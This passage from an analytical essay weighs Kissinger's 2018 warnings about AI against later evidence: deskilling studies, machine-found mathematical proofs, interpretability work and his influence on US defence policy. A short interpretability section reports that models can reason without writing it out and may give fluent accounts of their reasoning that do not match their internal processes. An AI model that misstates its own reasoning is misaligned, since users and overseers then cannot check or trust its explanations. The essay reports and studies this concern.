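A Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then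 fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first, so they had neither lost nor gained skill.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian data cover only six experienced doctors, so they are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not far from the Polish result. The Norwegian trial is larger and better planned, and it makes a large general loss of skill less likely, but it does not rule out a loss of skill from AI use. In any case, spotting a polyp depends on trained attention, and Kissinger was thinking of something broader.

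Much of the other writing on deskilling rests on surveys. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, for instance, reports an international survey of how people in one branch of lung medicine see the risk. Such a survey can show how worried they are, but not whether anyone's skills have declined, because people are poor judges of what they have learned. In the Turkish trial, students who had used the ordinary chatbot learned less but didn't think they had, and those who had used the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the others.

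### Mathematics in 2026

Kissinger feared results that people could use but not understand. Mathematics is a good place to look for such results because a mathematician can be certain that a statement is true without knowing why.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He found it with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, whose title quotes his announcement. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo it. Alpöge's three-dimensional example has the constant factor but no such inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification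 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it the same day with a separate proof-checking program.

So mathematicians were sure of the answer almost at once, but they still wanted to know where the example came from. A day later Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. "Digestion" has become the usual word for putting a machine's result into a form that people can understand. A digestion can be partial. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a few simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the example, but they can't yet explain the numbers that multiply them.

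*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), by the mathematician Alexander Gamburd, describes an earlier case that went better. In the spring, Liam Price had used exchanges with a language model to solve a problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman rewrote the solution so that people could read it, and a larger group, including Tao, then expanded it into a paper. The key idea also gave a cleaner proof of another of Erdős's conjectures, which suggests that the mathematicians understood it.

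A harder case followed on 8 September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 software agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a 166-page text and some 616,000 lines of code that let a program called Lean check every step. By 20 September, as far as Gamburd could discover, no human had read the text in full.

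Gamburd gives the best defence of Kissinger's title so far, though he mentions Kissinger only in a note. He argues that mathematics proved the Enlightenment's programme was possible, because a patient reader could follow Euclid back to the axioms without taking anyone's word for it. For three centuries, a theorem became certain only when someone had understood it. The proof assistant Lean can certify a proof that nobody has followed, so a theorem can now be certain without being understood. If mathematicians ever build on a theorem that no one can understand, Gamburd says, they will be accepting it on authority, as medieval believers accepted articles of faith. He quotes Kissinger's line about a technology in search of a philosophy, replies that mathematics is the one field that had the philosophy first, and asks whether mathematics will keep it.

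Gamburd thinks the danger arises when people accept what an AI tells them, which makes this a problem of deference, as it was for Kant. He deferred in this way himself when he posted some lines of Homer, in a translation he admired, that a language model had supplied from memory. The lines were wrong, though they had sounded right to him.

Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, thinks the problem is less serious. In his view the machines' proofs are badly written but not unreadable, and the bad writing is almost certainly a passing annoyance. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay unable to explain them. The first outside paper on the Navier–Stokes construction gives some support to both sides, because people needed AI to read OpenAI's text, but AI did help them read it. The paper relied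 heavily on Claude and ChatGPT to decipher what the text was stating, and did not claim to have verified that the construction was correct.

So far the evidence favors Gowers. Mathematicians who have tried to understand these results have usually made progress, and Gamburd's unreadable proof is still hypothetical. But understanding now comes after the proof and depends on someone caring enough to pursue it. Gowers himself fears that young people will stop training for work that machines do better, until no community of experts is left to understand the proofs. That would deskill a whole discipline, which is closer to what Kissinger had in mind than an unreadable proof is.

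### Explaining the machine itself

Mathematicians can understand a proof without knowing how the model found it. Kissinger also doubted that a machine could explain its own choices, and the evidence is more favourable to him on this point. For years Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, aimed to fully understand their mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved substantially towards work that can help with safety within about six to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a similar shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

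People also can't always rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The driverless car in Kissinger's essay replied that it did not know why it had acted, whereas a current model may give a fluent answer that a user can't easily check against what actually happened inside the model.

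Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that these networks are tangled, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in enormous models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, Kissinger mistook a difficulty of the first decade for a permanent one. But understanding individual neurons does not yet explain why a model recommended one policy over another.

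### The driverless-car forecast

Kissinger's one dated prediction was that driverless cars would probably be prevalent on the roads within a decade, by mid-2028. In late 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had roughly 2,500 of them, in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles. Even a hundredfold increase would put them at fewer than one vehicle in a thousand, so the prediction will almost certainly fail.

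Kissinger, like others, expected driverless cars too soon. His argument does not depend on when they arrive, but the error matters a little, because a society loses its habits of explanation only if it uses the machines widely, and driverless cars have spread far more slowly than he expected. Chatbots, which he did not foresee in 2018, spread much faster.

### From individuals to a civilisation

In these very different studies, much depends on what people do while the machine is working. The grandmasters tried each position before they saw the answer, then had to work out for themselves why it was right. Students who could ask for the solution fell behind, but those who got hints did not. The colonoscopy results are too mixed to add much. Kissinger was right that merely accepting a machine's results can weaken a person's abilities, but he was too pessimistic about whether people could learn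 from a machine that doesn't explain itself.

These studies do not measure whether a civilisation is losing its reason, and it is hard to see how a trial could. There is no second civilisation without AI to serve as a control group, and Kissinger never said what a loss of "explanatory power" would look like in practice. Researchers followed individuals, mostly for hours or months, and tested one skill at a time. A society can lose many such skills without losing its reason, as when most people stopped being able to navigate by the stars. It could also lose its power of explanation while every individual score held up, if schools stopped training the few people who work out why things are true, or if journals stopped requiring authors to give reasons.

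The studies also depend on a known right answer. Researchers can score a Go move by the chance of winning, an exam by its marking scheme, and a proof by whether it passes the checker. Kissinger worried most about history, politics and the values that parents pass on to children, where people disagree about what a right answer would be. To test this part of his argument, researchers could follow the same people for ten years and see whether those who take political or moral advice from AI can still give their own reasons and answer someone who disagrees.

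## What documents show about its influence on policymakers

Whether anyone in government acted on Kissinger's essay is easier to determine than whether he was right, because officials date what they write.

### The Mattis memo

In May 2018 James Mattis, then secretary of defense, quoted Kissinger's essay in a memo to President Donald Trump, as VentureBeat and other outlets reported. Cade Metz of The New York Times, who broke the story that August, wrote that Mattis also enclosed a copy. Mattis asked Trump for a national AI strategy and a presidential commission that could inspire a "whole of country effort". He thought the United States was not keeping pace with China, which had announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

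This is the most direct evidence tying the essay to someone in power. The essay was online by 16 May, so Mattis, or someone who worked for him, must have read it within about two weeks. He probably also took the idea of a presidential commission from it. Two bills to create an AI commission were already before Congress, but Mattis, like Kissinger, asked for a presidential one.

Still, what the public knows about the memo comes from Metz's report in the Times. McWillie, in an opinion article for the military news site SOFREP, complained that the memo was "still unreleased" and that people knew little more than that it existed. The accounts in VentureBeat, MeriTalk and Edwards (2018), *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy*, all repeat the Times, so they don't confirm it independently. Mattis may also have had reasons to quote Kissinger that had little to do with the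 essay's argument. The two had served together on the board of the blood-testing company Theranos, and Mattis might have cited such a famous diplomat to get the president's attention. Mattis's case about China owed nothing to the essay, in which Kissinger never names China.

Mattis quoted Kissinger's phrase "transformation of the human condition" in support of a national effort to get ahead in AI. He wanted the United States to lead in that transformation as well as in defence. Kissinger had used the phrase when he complained that governments were likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence before they explored its effects on people. This complaint applies most directly to the defence department, which Mattis ran.

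Trump never appointed the commission. In February 2019 he signed an executive order on AI that did not name China, as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted. The next day the Pentagon published a summary of its AI strategy, which described China's work on military AI as a threat to the international order.

### A borrowed sentence

The Pentagon had sent that strategy to Congress in June 2018, according to Inside Government Contracts (2018), weeks after Mattis wrote to Trump. The Department of Defense does not mention Kissinger in the summary, but one sentence in the preface follows a sentence near the end of his essay almost phrase by phrase.

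| The Atlantic | Department of Defense |
| --- | --- |
| "systematically explored its full scope" | "systematically explore AI's full potential" |
| "studied its implications" | "study its implications" |
| "begun the process of ultimate learning" | "begin the process of learning about its impact on defense" |

Any one of these phrases could appear in a government report by chance. But all three appear in the same order in a single sentence, and the head of the department had just sent the essay to the president, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who worked on the strategy very probably had the essay at hand. The published summary may differ from the text that went to Congress, so that person may have added the sentence as late as February 2019.

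The drafters also changed the sentence's purpose. Kissinger had been thinking mainly of humanistic traditions, but the drafters replaced his reference to "ultimate" learning with one to learning about defence.

The rest of the summary is about adopting AI faster. The department planned to use it to analyse imagery, predict when aircraft parts would fail and reduce repetitive office work. It expected this to free people for "higher-level reasoning and judgment", roughly the abilities Kissinger feared people would lose. One promise, to keep funding research into AI that can explain its decisions, does relate to his worries. But DARPA was funding that work before he wrote, and no programme in the strategy depended on the borrowed sentence.

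The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up on 27 June 2018 to carry out the strategy, is even weaker evidence of the essay's influence. In October 2016, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, had already recommended a central organisation for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Eric Schmidt chaired the board.

### The commission that Congress created

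The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) did not result from Kissinger's call for a commission, because it was proposed before his essay appeared. Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York, introduced the House bill, *H. R. 5356* (2018), on 20 March 2018. Gin (2018) described it on a patent-law blog on 5 April, about six weeks before the essay was published. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a companion bill on 9 May, according to LegiScan (2018). The Senate bill died in committee, but Congress included the commission in the annual defence act, which Trump signed in August, three months after the essay.

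The White House had also acted on AI before Kissinger published. On 10 May, at a summit with technology executives, it announced a committee to coordinate AI research across federal agencies (Associated Press, 2018). Its summary of the summit said that Trump's 2019 budget request was the first to make AI a research priority. His National Security Strategy of December 2017 had already singled out AI. C4ISRNET (2018) reported on that strategy and on Schmidt's call in November 2017 for an American response to China's AI plans.

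Legislators had proposed the NSCAI in March, before the essay appeared, so Kissinger cannot have originated it. The essay may have improved the commission's chances between May and August, while Congress was still working on the defence act. A member of Congress who already liked the idea could have found it useful to have Kissinger on the same side.

The commission also differed from the body of eminent thinkers Kissinger had in mind. Under the Senate bill, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, the secretaries of defense and commerce would choose three of the 15 members, and the leaders of six congressional committees would choose the other 12. Either the chair or the vice-chair had to come from national security, and the other had to be an economist or an expert on the American economy. The bill listed 14 subjects for the commission to consider, beginning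 with American competitiveness and then keeping a technological advantage. Ethics was eighth, after foreign investment, the recruitment of talent and the retraining of workers.

The final law kept much the same aim. It told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security and defence, according to an organisational document that the commission (2020) released after a freedom-of-information request. Congress had therefore already decided that the United States should advance AI, and asked the commission how to do it. Kissinger had wanted more of the effort to go into understanding AI.

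The members elected Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice-chair. The other members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but no philosopher or historian. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the country was not prepared to compete in the age of AI, and said the armed forces and intelligence agencies should be ready for it by 2025. They also wrote at length about privacy, civil liberties and whether officials could trust the systems they bought. These subjects concern how a democratic government should use AI, whereas Kissinger had asked whether people would still be able to explain their world.

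Kissinger's influence is hard to establish because he and the government may both have got their similar ideas about AI from Schmidt. Schmidt had drawn Kissinger into the subject, and he led both the board that proposed the Pentagon's AI centre and the commission that Congress created. On national competition, at least, Schmidt was making the case publicly before Kissinger had published anything on the subject.

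### Invitations and a think tank

Kissinger spoke at the NSCAI's conference in Washington on 5 November 2019, between his appearances at MIT and the Council on Foreign Relations. These invitations show that influential people wanted to hear him on AI, but they are poor evidence that he changed his hosts' minds, since such people had wanted to hear him on most subjects for fifty years. Congress had set the NSCAI's mandate more than a year before he spoke at its conference.

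Kissinger's influence on the Special Competitive Studies Project, or SCSP, is better documented. Schmidt founded this think tank in 2021 to carry on the NSCAI's work after the commission closed, and took several of its staff with him. In *A Letter from SCSP Chair & CEO*, a tribute to Kissinger, the think tank's leaders write that they drew part of their inspiration from the Special Studies Project, which he led in the 1950s.

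Nelson Rockefeller had started that project in 1956 with money from his family's foundation. Kissinger organised panels of prominent people, who studied defence, foreign policy, the economy and education and published reports for the public and for politicians. The best known report came out in January 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and called for a large increase in military spending. Schmidt's think tank borrowed this way of working. Its leaders say that America in the 1950s faced "an ideological adversary striving for nuclear parity", and they see China in much the same role today.

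The SCSP is therefore good evidence that Kissinger influenced people who advise the American government on AI. But the work it names as its model comes from his time as a Cold War strategist, more than sixty years before the essay, which suggests that the essay did not inspire the think tank. The SCSP does mention that he cared about AI's effect on human reasoning towards the end of his life.

### The turn to arms control

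The 2018 essay has nothing about treaties, but in his last years Kissinger linked AI to arms control, a subject on which governments were more used to listening to him. In a November 2022 talk at Washington National Cathedral, he called AI the new frontier of arms control. The columnist David Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that he said he had become "obsessed" with limiting AI's destructive power, and that without limits the great powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe". In a CBS interview the following May, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he said he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done for nuclear weapons.

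Kissinger had some standing to write about arms control. He made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear strategy, and as Nixon's national security adviser he helped negotiate the 1972 agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. In October 2023 he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in Foreign Affairs. They wanted the American and Chinese presidents to discuss the dangers of AI in person, and scientists from both countries to advise them.

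In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Allison (2024) recommends this article as a starting point for anyone who wants to learn from nuclear history. He argues that the early years after Hiroshima were more open than people remember. Tough-minded officials, as well as peace campaigners, were willing to consider drastic limits on the bomb, and he cites Henry Stimson, who was secretary of war when the United States dropped it. Allison suggests that if such people could think that way in 1945, their successors can think that way about AI.

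The comparison with nuclear arms control is useful for getting leaders to talk, but less useful for deciding what they should agree to. In 1972 two governments owned all the missiles in question, and each could photograph the other's silos from space. Private companies build most advanced AI, anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, and satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. These differences would make an AI agreement based on numerical limits very hard to check.

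On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kissinger may have influenced this. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and the two presidents discussed AI near San Francisco that November, a month after Kissinger's October 2023 article appeared and two weeks before he died.

But the idea in the Lima statement was older than the article. The NSCAI recommended in 2021 that Washington affirm human control over nuclear weapons and seek the same commitment from Beijing and Moscow. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment publicly in 2022. Kissinger may have made Xi more willing to talk about AI, and a private conversation might leave no public record. The only evidence for this is the order of events, though, and officials in Washington and Beijing had their own reasons to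 raise the subject.

Kissinger's standing in Washington had also slipped by then. In the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*, Zhu Feng, who teaches international relations at Nanjing University, says Kissinger still had influence, but less than before. The newspaper attributes this to growing agreement between Democrats and Republicans that the US should confront Beijing. That agreement had helped build support for a national AI strategy, but it made a strategy of talking to China harder to promote.

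### What friends and admirers say

Schmidt has given Kissinger the warmest credit. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, published in TIME in November 2025, two years after Kissinger's death, Schmidt called him "my friend and mentor" and described how he had turned from the dangers of nuclear weapons to those of AI. Neither Schmidt nor Allison is a disinterested judge of how much Kissinger mattered, because Schmidt co-wrote Kissinger's last book and Allison was recommending an article he himself had helped to write.

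Schmidt is a good witness mainly to Kissinger's effect on his own thinking. Few people outside government did more to shape American AI policy between 2016 and 2021, so if Kissinger changed how Schmidt thought, he may have had more influence than the documents show. But Schmidt's main public cause in those years was competition with China, which he had taken up before the essay. Kissinger's influence is easier to see in the books they wrote together than in the NSCAI's recommendations.

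The latest tribute is *Kissincer süni intellekt məsələsində niyə haqlı idi* (2026), published by the Azerbaijani outlet ANS Press on 4 December 2026. It summarises an article in The National Interest, an American foreign-policy magazine, on why Kissinger had been right about AI. Foreign-policy writers evidently still read him, but an article published eight years after the essay can't show what officials did with it. According to ANS Press, much of the article argues that lawyers, engineers and consultants will get more done with AI while clerical workers lose ground, and that a small group of technology companies may gain dangerous political influence. Kissinger's essay does not discuss jobs.

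The article quotes Kissinger's line about a world that grows more transparent and more mysterious, and repeats his call for a guiding philosophy. It also addresses who is responsible for what an AI system does, a question he left open in 2018. It concludes that people are responsible, because nobody can jail a machine or take away its licence.
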